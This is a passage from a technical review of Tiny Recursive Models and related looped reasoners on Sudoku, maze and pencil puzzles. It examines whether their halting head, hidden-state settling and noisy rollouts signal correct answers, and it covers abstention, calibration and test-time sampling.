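| Puzzle type | Puzzles | Solved | Wrong grids rejected | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99 | 43 | 55 of 56 | 44.4% | 97.7% |
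| Lightup | 55 | 51 | 4 of 4 | 92.7% | 100% |
| Heyawake | 69 | 58 | 8 of 11 | 88.4% | 95.1% |
| Tapa | 26 | 13 | 9 of 13 | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Nurikabe | 59 | 47 | 8 of 12 | 86.4% | 92.2% |

The head failed to reject one of 60 wrong grids on Sudoku and Lightup, and 11 of 36 on the other three puzzle types. The Sudoku result replicates the finding from the Sudoku-Extreme model. Unlike that model, this one uses self-attention and has to handle several puzzle types at once. Across both models, the head rejected 195 of 197 wrong Sudoku grids and none of the 902 right ones.

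It is unclear why the head does worse on the other three types. A shortage of training puzzles can't be the whole reason, because Heyawake had by far the most (4,086, against 708 for Sudoku). The difference may come from the rules. In Heyawake, Tapa and Nurikabe, all the cells of one colour must form a single connected region, so a grid can look right in every small area and still be wrong as a whole. Sudoku and Lightup have no such rule, and a mistake always shows up within some row, column, block or line of sight. This explanation is a guess, and 36 wrong grids from one model are too few to test it.

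The head accepts 13 right Tapa grids and 4 wrong ones. If one mistake cancels four right answers, the accepted answers score 13 − 16 = −3, which is worse than not answering any Tapa puzzles. The 94.6% for the whole validation set does not reflect this, because most accepted answers come from puzzle types on which the model or its head does well. A system that uses the halting head to abstain would need a separate check for each puzzle type.

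The halting head detects more than unfinished work, because its logit also carries information about failures that more time does not fix. Most of the 140 Sudoku-Extreme grids it rejected were unfinished, and 104 became correct when Illouz let the recursion run for up to 16 more passes, but the other 36 stayed wrong. On the Pencil Puzzle Bench validation set, running longer corrected only 15 of the rejected puzzles and left 69 wrong.

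A head trained on few finished wrong grids might approve any grid that looks complete. If this happened often, the head would accept many wrong grids, but on Sudoku it accepts almost none. The wrong Tapa and Nurikabe grids it accepts could be mistakes of this kind, but Illouz doesn't describe what they look like.

### How far the counts carry over

The evidence comes from very few models. Illouz used one checkpoint for each benchmark, and training varies enough that another checkpoint could have a noticeably different head. Illouz also reconstructed the Pencil Puzzle Bench model, because Sghaier and colleagues did not publish every detail of how they prepared the data. Their model solves 81.2% of its validation puzzles and Illouz's solves 68.8%, though each study drew its own validation set. Nobody has published acceptance counts for the stronger model.

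Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, trained Tiny Recursive Models with a different optimiser and more updates per supervision step than Illouz, and weighted the halting loss at 0.05 rather than 0.5. According to Illouz, Dillon also found that the halting logit stays negative on most failures. This suggests that the head's behaviour doesn't depend on one training recipe, although "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

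Selective accuracy also depends on how hard the puzzles are. Let a be the model's accuracy without abstention and m the share of wrong grids that the head accepts. If the head rejects no right grids, then

$$\text{selective accuracy} = \frac{a}{a + m\,(1-a)}$$

With m at 12.5%, as on the Pencil Puzzle Bench validation set, a model with 90% accuracy gets a selective accuracy of 98.6%, and a model with 50% accuracy gets 88.9%. The head is equally good at catching mistakes in both cases, but the second model makes more of them.

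This matters because test sets for the same game differ a lot in difficulty. Krishna and colleagues used 1,000 Sudokus from a list of the hardest that players had collected, and their two models solved 59.2% and 74.4% of them in a standard pass. If a head accepted one in 141 wrong grids there too, the weaker model's selective accuracy would still be 99.5%. If it accepted one in eight, the figure would be 92.1%. Krishna and colleagues studied how the hidden states move and did not count how many of the models' 408 and 256 wrong grids the heads would have accepted, so it is unknown which figure is closer. These puzzles would test the heads better than a random sample because they produce more mistakes. Sghaier and colleagues found the head much less reliable on mazes.

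### Thresholds for stopping

Several studies vary a threshold on the halting output. In nearly all of them, the threshold determines when the model stops computing and the model answers every puzzle, so they do not test abstention.

Ge and colleagues tested two stopping rules for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on Sudoku. The first applies the logistic function to the halting output, and the second applies it to the halting output minus the continuing output. Both stop a puzzle when the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the second rule is the same as the one used in training. The researchers varied the threshold under both rules and plotted the share of correct cells, the share of fully correct grids and the average number of steps. Neither rule beat running every step.

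In this experiment, a puzzle that never reaches the threshold runs to the last step and its answer still counts, so coverage is always 100%. At a threshold of 1 no puzzle can stop early, so the accuracy curve has to end at the accuracy of the full run. Lower accuracy at a smaller threshold means that the head stopped the model on wrong grids that later steps would have corrected. Mistakes that the model would never have corrected, which abstention is supposed to catch, don't affect the curve because the answer is wrong whether the model stops or continues.

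Ge and colleagues could have used the same runs to answer the question about abstention by reporting accuracy separately for puzzles that crossed the threshold and puzzles that never did. They give only curves for all puzzles together, so the two accuracies can't be worked out from their results.

*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), a study of compressing looped models, has more precise figures on stopping early. For each model, it selects the rule that uses the fewest steps while losing no more than 0.5 points of accuracy against the full 16 steps. For an attention-based Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku, the selected rule was to stop at the first logit above zero. For the attention-free version, the logit had to stay above zero for two steps in a row. Stopping at the first positive logit would have used fewer steps, so it must have lowered that model's accuracy by more than half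 a point. This implies that the logit sometimes turns positive while the answer is still wrong, which is consistent with Illouz's choice to read the head at the end of the pass.

Compression can damage a model so badly that later steps replace right answers it had already found with wrong ones. In one Sudoku model damaged this way, stopping at a threshold on the raw halting logit raised accuracy by 12.9 points, while the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.0 point at full precision. So a head trained with the intact model could still pick out right answers after compression had altered the weights. But this gain too was measured over all puzzles, with no answer withheld.

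Studies of related architectures have similar gaps. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) varies a stopping threshold on Sudoku-Extreme and reports accuracy against computation. It also reports "coverage", but uses the word to mean the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that the model finds. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) comes closest to giving a coverage figure for abstention. It tests a different looped model on 42,023 Sudoku-Extreme boards, with a stopping rule that certifies an answer if the model meets a condition within 35,000 steps. The rule certified answers for 98.0% of the boards, and a user could treat the other 2% as abstentions. But this is a single operating point from another model and another stopping rule, so we can't infer from it how a Tiny Recursive Model's halting head would behave at different thresholds.

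### The missing calibration measurements

Nobody appears to have published a calibration error, a reliability diagram or a risk-coverage curve for the halting head of either model. A reliability diagram plots actual accuracy against stated confidence, and a risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among released answers as the system answers fewer questions. The published results measure how well the halting head separates correct answers from incorrect ones, mostly at a single threshold of zero.

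Two invented cases, both consistent with Illouz's counts on the 308 validation puzzles, show how much the effect of raising the threshold could vary. In both, the right answers have a logit of +6 and the rejected wrong ones have −6, matching the averages from Sghaier and colleagues. In the first case, the 12 accepted mistakes also have +6. The model is 99.75% confident in each of them, and no threshold can remove them without removing the right answers too. In the second case, the 12 mistakes have logits just above zero, so raising the threshold to a logit of 1 removes them all and leaves a selective accuracy of 100%.

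These systems are completely different for a user, but their expected calibration errors are about 0.04 and 0.02. Both numbers look good because most of the answers are right or correctly rejected. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of a similar effect in language models. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies how language models state confidence, reports calibration error together with the Brier score and the AUROC. Halting heads need to be evaluated with all three measures too.

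*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports similar measurements for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which answered 49.6% of its test questions correctly. Answering only the half of the questions with the best scores raised accuracy to between 62.3% and 66.2%, depending on which score was used, and to 67.4% with three scores combined. The model's raw confidence had a calibration error of 0.181, which fell to between 0.014 and 0.032 after the researchers remapped it using separate labelled questions. Illouz's model has a similar accuracy (43%) on the Sudokus in Pencil Puzzle Bench, and its halting head accepts 44% of the answers, of which 97.7% are correct. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, since a Sudoku, unlike most questions, contains everything needed to check the answer. The figures still give some idea of how strongly the halting head separates right answers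 from wrong ones.

Remapping would probably work for a halting head too, as long as the wrong answers it accepts have lower logits than the right ones. Testing this requires many accepted wrong answers, and Sudoku-Extreme has enough puzzles to produce them. Illouz ran the standard pass on all 422,786 test puzzles and got 86.5% right, but published acceptance counts for only 1,000 of them. The full set contains about 57,000 wrong grids. If the head accepts one in 141 of these, there would be roughly 400 accepted wrong answers, enough to draw a reliability diagram and see whether a higher threshold would remove them. Illouz has released both trained models, and the run would take about eleven minutes on one graphics processor at the speed Sghaier and colleagues measured for a standard pass on pencil puzzles, 640 puzzles per second.

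## Observation of the recursion: whether speed and settling signal a right answer

The halting logit is a single number, usually read at the end of the pass. An observer can also record how many steps the model takes before its halting head accepts a grid, and whether the hidden state settles or keeps changing. Both measurements add almost no computation and need no retraining. If right answers take fewer steps, or if the hidden state settles only when the answer is right, these measurements can serve as a measure of confidence.

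### The courses a run can take

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's error on single Sudokus. The error drops quickly to a fairly low value, stays there for many steps, and then either remains there or falls to zero almost at once. Averaged over many puzzles, however, a recursive model's error falls smoothly from step to step, so the improvement looks gradual.

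They describe two kinds of success and two kinds of failure. In a quick success, the state reaches the right answer within the first few steps and stays there. In a delayed success, the state first stays in a basin (a region of hidden states that is hard for the recursion to leave) where the decoded grid is wrong, then jumps to the right answer in a step or two. In a failure, the state either keeps wandering or oscillating, or converges to a fixed point (a state that the network maps back to itself) that decodes to a wrong grid.

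Ren and Liu illustrate these courses with individual puzzles but give no frequencies. Krishna and colleagues provide some for the Tiny Recursive Model, which they ran on 1,000 very hard Sudokus. Their attention-based model solved 592 puzzles in a standard pass and another 283 by step 512, leaving 125 unsolved. Their attention-free model solved 744 in a standard pass and another 175 by step 512, leaving 81 unsolved. The attention-based model's median late solution came at step 62. The measurements also show the leap, with the answer state changing by 24% of its own size in the step before a late solution and by 88% in the step that produced it.

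Difficulty ratings don't predict which puzzles stay unsolved. The 125 unsolved puzzles even have a slightly lower median rating than the rest.

### Speed

Dillon tested speed as a signal by holding a race. Three separately trained Tiny Recursive Models each received a Sudoku in four rotations, which makes twelve parallel chains. The first chain whose halting logit rose above zero supplied the answer. This rule solved 97.2% of the puzzles, whereas averaging the probabilities of all twelve chains solved 91.5%. It was also about ten times cheaper, at 18.5 steps per puzzle summed over the chains instead of 192. (These steps are larger than usual, with 60 applications of the network instead of 21.)

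Across puzzles, fast answers are right more often than slow ones. On 86.3% of the puzzles, at least one chain halted at the first step, and 99.2% of the answers to those puzzles were right. Accuracy was 78% on puzzles that needed eight or more steps. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses four, the fast answers gain 96 points per hundred and the slow ones lose 10, so a user with that penalty should release the fast answers and withhold the slow ones.

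It is less clear that speed adds anything to the halting head. A chain "finishes" when its halting logit passes zero, so its speed is an early reading of that same head. Releasing only the answers from the first step would give 86.3% coverage and 99.2% selective accuracy. Illouz's single model, read once at the end of a standard pass, had almost the same coverage (86.0%) and 99.9% selective accuracy. The models and test samples differ, so the gap may not mean much, but a plausible reason for it is that running twelve chains gives twelve chances for a wrong grid to be accepted early.

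The comparison with averaging doesn't isolate speed either. Averaging counts every chain equally, including those that never halt. Dillon found that fewer than 5% of failed puzzles halt before step eight, so ignoring the chains that had not halted might recover much of the gain. A better test would compare the first chain to halt with the chain with the highest logit at the end.

Dillon also tracked how the halting signal develops during training:

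| Training step | Puzzles solved | Average halting step | Correlation of the halting signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.2% | 15.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,500 | 19.3% | 13.9 | 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 30.8% | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| 4,500 | 73.5% | 6.1 | 1.00 |
| 6,500 | 84.7% | 4.4 | 1.00 |

The paper defines the last column only as the correlation between "predicted halt and actual convergence". Dillon calls the values early in training near-perfect calibration, but a correlation does not measure calibration. If convergence means that the answer is right, the figure is believable, since Illouz's Sudoku counts would give a correlation of 0.996 between acceptance and correctness. If it means that the state has stopped changing, the column shows that the head detects when this happens, and a state can stop changing on a wrong answer.

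Speed partly reflects how hard a puzzle is. For the ordinary model, the number of steps before halting has a correlation of 0.61 with the work a conventional backtracking solver needs. Speed is still usable for deciding when to abstain, because models get hard puzzles wrong more often. But a slow answer to a hard puzzle may deserve more trust than an equally slow answer to an easy one.

The race requires several models, so Dillon tried to get its benefit from one. In the paper's winner-take-all training, a single model runs from four different starting values of the reasoning state. After each supervision step, only the run with the lowest error on the cells is used to adjust the weights. All four runs continue from the winner's answer state, but each keeps its own reasoning state. At test time the model needs just one run, and it solves 96.9% of the puzzles, compared with 85.5% for the ordinary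 model. Training takes four times as long.

The motivation was a count of avoidable failures. The ordinary model got 2,037 puzzles wrong, but it solved 1,820 of them (89%) under at least one of eight relabellings of the digits. Dillon infers an accuracy ceiling of about 99%. That number is a little uncertain, because a model with 85.5% accuracy should fail about 5,600 of the 38,400 test puzzles, not 2,037. Applying the 89% to the reported failure rate gives 98.4%.

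Winner-take-all training may also push the halting head's probabilities too high. The head trains only on the winning run of four, but in use it scores a single run, which is less likely to be right. Nobody seems to have checked this.

### Settling

A state has settled when another step hardly changes it. The usual measure is the size of the change relative to the size of the state $s$:

$$\delta_t = \frac{\lVert s_t - s_{t-1} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-1} \rVert}$$

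Hakimi (2026), in *Form Follows Function*, makes the most direct claim that settling signals a reliable answer. The paper presents the Recursive Stem Model, a relative of the Tiny Recursive Model that computes its training error only after the last round of recursion. The model trains with about 20 rounds but can run for about 20,000 at test time, and it solves 97.5% of Sudoku-Extreme. Hakimi argues that failure to settle indicates that the model has no viable solution, and that this warning could guard against confident false answers. The paper supports this with example runs, in which the decoded grid stops changing once it is right, but does not count how often the warning is correct.

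Hakimi adds that a settled answer is not necessarily correct, and suggests pairing it with a rule checker. But a checker makes settling unnecessary as a sign of correctness. On tasks without a checker, such as ARC-AGI, settling has to indicate correctness on its own.

Krishna and colleagues provide better evidence that settling signals a right answer. At step 16, the reasoning state of their attention-based model changed by a median of 2.5% per step on puzzles it had already solved, and by 76% on those it would solve later. By step 512, the state was changing as little on the puzzles solved late as on those solved early, but it was still changing substantially in runs that had found no solution.

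They also measured whether a small push along the state's own direction of travel shrinks at the next step, which is roughly the same as asking whether each change is smaller than the last. One can treat this as an abstention rule that releases an answer only if the changes are shrinking:

| | Step 16 | Step 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, among puzzles solved by step 16 | 74% | 96% |
| Shrinking, among puzzles solved at steps 17 to 512 | 24% | 92% |
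| Shrinking, among puzzles never solved | 12% | 30% |
| Accuracy when answering everything | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| Implied coverage | 52% | 87% |
| Implied selective accuracy | 84% | 96% |

The last two rows weight the measured shares by group size, and are rough because each share comes from 50 puzzles. The rule helps at both depths, but it is not a strong filter, since at step 512 it would still let through almost a third of the wrong answers.

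At step 16, runs that succeed later move about as much as runs that never succeed, so the amount of movement at that step doesn't indicate which runs will eventually succeed.

### Stable wrong answers

Ren and Liu found that the recursion can settle on a wrong answer, so a settled state doesn't guarantee a right one. For one puzzle, they located two fixed points, one right and one wrong, and started the recursion from many places around them. The state moved towards whichever was closer. It reached the solution in a step or two when it started near the right one, but stayed trapped for many steps or permanently when it started near the wrong one.

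Ren and Liu counted the conflicts in a wrong grid, meaning repeated digits in its rows, columns and blocks, to see why the network's state might settle on a wrong grid. On the straight path from the wrong fixed point to the right one, this count first rises slightly and then falls to zero. So the wrong grid is a shallow local optimum, where small changes add conflicts even though a large one would remove them all. They don't claim that the network minimises conflicts.

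Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, measured how common settled failures are. They examined 4,320 Sudokus that one Tiny Recursive Model still got wrong with an average budget of 6,400 steps per puzzle. The state kept moving irregularly on 4,073 of them (94%) and had almost stopped on 239 (5.5%). The other eight were periodic or unclear. So after a long run, withholding every answer whose state is still moving would catch nearly all of this model's Sudoku failures.

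The remaining 239 wrong answers are hard to tell from right answers by their stability. Shi and colleagues estimated that a small disturbance to the settled state shrinks by about 8% per step at these wrong answers. They then reached right answers to many of the same puzzles by adding a hint and later removing it, and disturbances there also shrank by about 8% per step. Both estimates are approximate. Random pushes as large as the state itself never changed any of the 239 wrong grids within 64 further steps.

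One of these settled grids obeys every row, column and block rule but is wrong because the model overwrote a digit given in the puzzle. Counting conflicts would miss this error, but comparing the output with the given digits would catch it. Unlike a full rule checker, that comparison can be used for any task whose answer must preserve parts of the input.

A state can keep moving while confined to a basin, so motion doesn't necessarily mean that a search is still under way. Most of the 4,073 moving failures were confined. When Shi and colleagues pushed them off course, over 99% of the runs returned to the region they had been moving through.

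### Mazes and other puzzles

Extra steps help much less on mazes than on Sudoku. Shi and colleagues let the Tiny Recursive Model run for up to 6,400 steps and used a checker to pick out any right answer along the way. Sudoku accuracy rose from 86.0% to 98.2%, but maze accuracy stayed at 91.6%, so continuing didn't correct the wrong maze answers.

There is little evidence on whether the model's state has settled when it gives a wrong maze answer. Shi and colleagues analyse one maze in detail where the state settles on a wrong path, changing by less than a millionth of its size per step. But Ren and Liu report that in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the state is still unstable at the end of most failed mazes, and that wrong fixed points are rarer than on Sudoku. So it would be too strong to say that the state keeps changing when a Sudoku answer is wrong but settles when a maze answer is wrong.

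On logic puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a run can reach a right answer without settling. Shi and colleagues show a Light-Up run that cycles through three states and a Nurikabe run that traces a loop, both with right answers at the recorded endpoint. A Tapa run that cycles through seven states has a wrong answer there. They chose these examples to show what can happen, so we can't use them to estimate how often it does, but a rule that requires the state to stop changing would withhold some right answers.

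### How the answer depends on the stopping depth

If the state never settles, the answer can depend on when the observer stops the run. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) shows this on a maze for an equilibrium reasoner, a related recursive model. The model's state cycles between right and wrong answers, so stopping a few steps later can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

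Running the model for more steps can make its answer worse, even on trivial puzzles. Ren and Liu gave the Hierarchical Reasoning Model Sudokus with only one row or one cell missing. It often found the solution in the first steps and then changed it to a wrong grid, and it held a stable answer only about 75% of the time. They attribute this to the extremely hard training puzzles, on which they say the model gets little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. Adding partly solved copies of the training puzzles fixed the problem and raised accuracy on the hard test puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

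Shi and colleagues also tried running the model for a long time and returning the grid to which the halting head gave the highest logit. On Sudoku this scored 98.1%, almost the same as the checker's 98.2%. On mazes it scored 85.1%, while the checker and an ordinary 16-step run each scored 91.6%. In about 6.5% of mazes, therefore, the run contained a right answer but the head gave a wrong one a higher logit. A longer run gives the head more chances to make this mistake.

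Inui and colleagues avoid choosing a step at all. They average the output head's scores $g(s_t)$ over the whole run, optionally leaving out the first steps, and decode the average:

$$\hat{z}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(s_t)$$

If the state keeps repeating the same loop, this average approaches a limit, and the answer stops depending on $T$. The method made predictions more stable and improved accuracy in many of the maze and Sudoku settings tested, whether only the output head or the whole model was retrained.

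The average doesn't come with a confidence estimate, but the share of steps in the run at which the model gives its final answer could serve as one. An answer that appears at 60% of the steps is presumably less likely to be right than one that appears at all of them. But a state that settled on a wrong grid would also score 100%, so this measure, like settling, can't detect that kind of error.

### When settling is informative

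The link between settling and correctness probably comes from deep supervision. At every supervision step, a wrong grid produces a large error, and training adjusts the weights so that the state keeps changing. A right grid produces almost no error. So on the training puzzles, the state should settle only on right answers. Nothing enforces this on new puzzles, and it didn't generalize to the 239 settled failures.

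If this account is right, a different training loss should weaken the link, and it does. Inui and colleagues trained some models from scratch on the averaged scores, which does not push the state to settle. In some settings, these models settled less often than the originals but were still highly accurate on runs that did not settle, so a failure to settle did not signal a wrong answer.

Settling is therefore most useful for a model trained to hold its answer, on puzzles where labelled examples have shown that wrong answers rarely stop changing. Sudoku meets that condition reasonably well. If a Sudoku answer is still changing at step 16, that is a reason to keep computing, and if it is still changing after several hundred steps, that is a reason to abstain. For mazes and most pencil puzzles, nobody has published the counts needed to justify either rule.

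Even on Sudoku, a few settled answers are wrong, and catching them requires a second signal. The halting logit is the obvious candidate, but it can help only if the halting head has learned to detect correctness. If the head has learned only to detect that an answer has settled, it would accept all 239 of the settled wrong grids.

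## Experiments that add randomness at test time

A Tiny Recursive Model is deterministic, so it makes exactly the same mistakes on every rerun, and a user can't measure how often its answers vary.

With random noise, each run, or rollout, can end in a different grid, so a user can count how many rollouts agree or compare their halting logits. The experiments were mainly meant to raise accuracy, and they did. Their results on confidence are less encouraging.

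### Noise in the reasoning state

Sghaier and colleagues call their method Probabilistic TRM. It works on an already trained model and starts K rollouts of a puzzle from the same two states. Before every supervision step, each rollout adds fresh Gaussian noise to its reasoning state:

$$z \leftarrow z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The supervision step then runs as usual. After the last step, the procedure returns the grid from the rollout with the highest halting logit.

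On one pencil puzzle that the ordinary model gets wrong, 92 of 100 rollouts stayed in the same basin and 8 escaped and reached a right answer. None of the first 5 rollouts escaped, and only one of the first 25 did. If each rollout has an 8% chance of escaping, 25 rollouts contain at least one right answer about 88% of the time, and 100 almost always do. The procedure still needs a way to select that answer from among the wrong ones.

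Pass@K counts a puzzle as solved if any of the K rollouts is right, best-Q@K if the rollout with the highest halting logit is right, and mode@K if the most frequent grid is right. On 313 validation puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a single noisy rollout solved 80.0%, slightly fewer than the standard pass (81.2%). With 100 rollouts, pass@K was 96.0%, best-Q@K 94.6% and mode@K 86.2%. The halting head picked a right answer for nearly every puzzle that had one among its rollouts, and solved about 26 more puzzles than a majority vote over the same rollouts. One long run without noise, using the same computation, solved only 83.4%.

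Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.28% to 98.75% with 100 rollouts of 64 steps each, and pass@K was 99.06%. The rollouts take 400 times as much computation as a standard pass.

The effect of the noise depends on when it is added. In tests with 25 rollouts on the pencil puzzles, best-Q@K was 91.8% with noise at every step, 89.6% with noise only at the start, and 85.6% with noise only in the second half of the run. Late noise apparently does little to help a rollout that has already entered a bad basin.

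Sghaier and colleagues also tried running the model once and sampling each cell's symbol from the output head's probabilities, as language models do. Even with 100 samples per puzzle, pass@K rose only from 81.2% to 81.5%. The cells are sampled independently, so changing one digit usually breaks the grid instead of producing another consistent one. Sampling also leaves the answer state unchanged, so the halting head gives every sampled grid the same score.

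Another attempt used the halting head to steer rollouts. At each step, the researchers added noise to the hidden state and pushed it in the direction that raised the halting logit. Accuracy was essentially the same with noise alone. The head can be used to evaluate where a rollout has ended up, but its gradient did not help rollouts reach a right answer.

### Which state to randomise

Probabilistic TRM runs all its rollouts on every puzzle, including those that the model has already solved. Gated Answer Resampling, the method that Illouz proposes, retries only the puzzles that the halting head rejects:

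1. Run a standard pass and release the grid if the halting logit is at least zero.
2. Otherwise, return both states to their starting values. In the answer state, replace the vector of every cell that the puzzle leaves open with a random vector of the same length.
3. Run another 16 supervision steps and release the grid if the logit is now at least zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a fixed number of retries. If the head accepts none of the grids, return the one with the highest logit.

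With up to 64 retries, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 99.4% on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and from 68.8% to 85.6% on 308 validation puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench. The average compute per puzzle was 2.03 standard passes on Sudoku and 7.08 on the pencil puzzles. Illouz also ran Probabilistic TRM on the same two models with its largest published budgets, and it reached 98.6% on Sudoku with 400 passes per puzzle and 80.0% on the pencil puzzles with 300.

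Much of the difference comes from randomising the answer state instead of the reasoning state. Illouz tested this by varying only what a retry changes. The table shows the share of the puzzles the standard pass failed (141 Sudokus and 96 pencil puzzles) that had correct answers after 16 retries. A retry either continues from where the failed run stopped or restarts from the beginning.

| What each retry randomises | Sudoku, continuing | Sudoku, restarting | Pencil puzzles, continuing | Pencil puzzles, restarting |
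|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.8% | 0% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Reasoning state, noise before every step | 70.7% | 78.3% | 17.7% | 24.7% |
| Reasoning state, replaced once | 74.2% | 78.5% | 19.1% | 21.2% |
| Answer state, replaced once | 88.7% | 87.7% | 34.4% | 39.9% |

When a retry continues a failed run, randomising the reasoning state adds almost nothing to the benefit of running longer. Illouz explains this by the order of the updates. The network reads a new reasoning state once and then overwrites it using the puzzle and the old answer state, whereas a new answer state stays in place for the next seven updates. One supervision step after Illouz replaced the open cells of the reasoning state, that state had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with its counterpart in an undisturbed copy of the run (1 means the same direction). Replacing the answer state instead changed the reasoning state more,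 lowering its similarity to 0.57.

Efstathiou and Balwani (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, had already tried randomising the initial answer in a small proof of concept on Sudoku. According to Illouz, they attribute the model's failures to the starting answer rather than to too few steps. The table supports the idea that the answer state is important, but running the model longer without randomness also corrects most of the Sudoku failures.

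Illouz chose the kind of retry using the same puzzles that were used to measure the reported accuracies, and used one trained model per benchmark. The advantage over the reasoning state is probably too large to be explained by that choice, but the reported accuracies may be slightly too high.

If the recursion removes most of the noise added to the reasoning state, rollouts can agree even when the answer is unreliable. Their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence of a reliable answer than the same agreement among rollouts with different starting answers.

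### Weighting rollouts while they run

Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, use the halting head throughout the run instead of only at the end. Their method is a particle filter, a standard technique for following many random paths and concentrating effort on the promising ones. It starts 16 copies of the recursion with equal weights and adds noise to both states. After each of the 48 answer-state updates, it multiplies the weight w of every copy by the head's current confidence, raised to a small power β:

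$$w \leftarrow w \cdot \sigma(\hat q)^{\beta}$$

For Sudoku, β is 0.25, so in one update a copy with a confidence of 0.9 keeps 97% of its weight and a copy with a confidence of 0.01 keeps 32%. The filter then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. When a few copies hold most of the weight, it drops the weakest copies, duplicates the strongest and makes all weights equal again. At the end, it returns the grid of the copy with the highest weight.

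On Sudoku-Extreme, the filter solved 98.0% of the puzzles, against 85.9% for a standard pass. On four types of pencil puzzle for which the researchers tuned nothing, it solved 77.9% instead of 62.5%. It uses 16 times the computation of a standard pass. They also compared it with simpler ways of choosing among 16 noisy rollouts, at the same cost:

| How the answer is chosen | Sudoku-Extreme | Sudokus that the standard pass fails | Pencil puzzles, validation |
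|---|---|---|---|
| One noisy rollout | 84.3% | 35.7% | 63.6% |
| Most frequent grid | 96.8% | 79.5% | 67.7% |
| Highest final halting logit | 98.1% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Highest total log-confidence over the run | 98.1% | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Particle filter | 98.0% | 85.9% | 77.9% |
| Any rollout right | 98.1% | 88.4% | 82.8% |

The filter did no better than choosing the rollout with the highest final logit, as Probabilistic TRM does. On the pencil puzzles, where correct rollouts are often a minority, both methods did much better than voting.

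Corbett and colleagues damaged the halting head by adding random errors to every logit, with a standard deviation of 16, which is larger than the usual gap between right and wrong answers. On the Sudokus that the standard pass fails, this reduced the accuracy of choosing by the final logit from 88.4% to 65.3%, but that of choosing by the total over the run only from 88.1% to 83.9%. A total over 48 logits averages out errors that vary from step to step. A real head's errors may be more persistent, because a rollout that has settled on a wrong grid would get much the same logit at every step. In the undamaged comparison on pencil puzzles, the total was no better than the final logit.

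### What a vote measures

For these models, the share of votes for a grid estimates how often the noisy recursion ends at that grid. More rollouts make this estimate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the probability that the grid is right. If 90 of 100 rollouts give the same answer, that answer is not necessarily 90% likely to be right, although people often interpret agreement that way.

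On the puzzle where 8 of 100 rollouts succeeded, the correct grid gets 8% of the votes. The halting head may still assign that grid a probability of being correct close to 1, and this would be justified because a solution can be hard to find but easy to recognise. In Corbett and colleagues' tests on 15 held-out Sudokus from Pencil Puzzle Bench, the most frequent grid was correct 28.0% of the time, slightly less than the average single rollout (31.4%), while the grid with the highest logit was correct 69.3% of the time.

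The vote share also depends on how much noise the user adds. With no noise, all rollouts agree, so the vote share is always 100%. More noise generally produces more disagreement, so the same model can look certain or uncertain about the same puzzle. Researchers choose the noise scale σ for accuracy, but accuracy may change little over a wide range of σ. On Illouz's pencil-puzzle model, best-Q@25 varied by less than one percentage point between σ = 0.1 and σ = 1.0. Sghaier and colleagues used 0.2 for their model, while Illouz settled on 1.5 after finding that larger values worked better. Choosing σ for accuracy does not ensure that an answer's vote share matches the probability that it is right.

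The weights of the particle filter have a similar problem, even though Corbett and colleagues describe the method as approximate inference over paths of reasoning. Take two copies whose confidences stay at 0.9 and 0.6 for all 48 updates. Without duplication, the ratio of their weights would be

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.6}\right)^{0.25 \times 48} = 1.5^{12} \approx 130$$

so the first copy would end with more than 99% of the weight. The filter counts the head's opinion 48 times, although the later readings may contain no new evidence. A different β would give different weights, and the researchers chose β for accuracy too.

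Disagreement may still separate right answers from wrong ones. Corbett and colleagues tested a version of this for single cells by measuring how widely the weighted copies spread over the possible digits, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even spread. This measure had an AUROC of 0.834 for telling right cells from wrong ones on the ordinary Sudoku test set, and 0.710 on the Sudokus that the standard pass fails.

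They also report that abstaining on the most uncertain tenth raised the share of exactly solved puzzles to 100.0% on the test set and 99.7% on the hard set. Presumably they withheld the most uncertain *cells* and checked only the rest, because withholding a tenth of the puzzles couldn't produce the second figure. The filter solves 85.9% of the hard set, so removing 10% of the puzzles could raise accuracy to at most 85.9/90, or 95.4%. Withholding cells would help someone who can use a partly completed grid, but it doesn't identify which complete grids to trust.

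A plot in the same paper is more relevant to abstention. On the hard set, every puzzle whose average spread was below about 0.1, both at the end and over the run, was answered correctly. The paper doesn't say how many puzzles fell below that line, so the coverage is unknown. The filter also causes some of the agreement, because it duplicates the copies that the halting head scores higher. No one has reported the simplest measurement, which is accuracy at each level of vote share for complete grids.

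### The halting head under noise

The halting head was trained on states from runs without noise, so its scores may be less reliable on noisy ones. Corbett and colleagues measured its calibration on noisy runs, a measurement that is missing for the standard pass. They pooled 16 noisy rollouts for every test puzzle and compared the head's confidence with whether each rollout was right. On Sudoku-Extreme, they report an AUROC of 1.000 and a calibration error that rounds to 0.000 at the end of the run. The figures were 0.989 and 0.033 on 42 held-out pencil puzzles, but the head did far worse on mazes.

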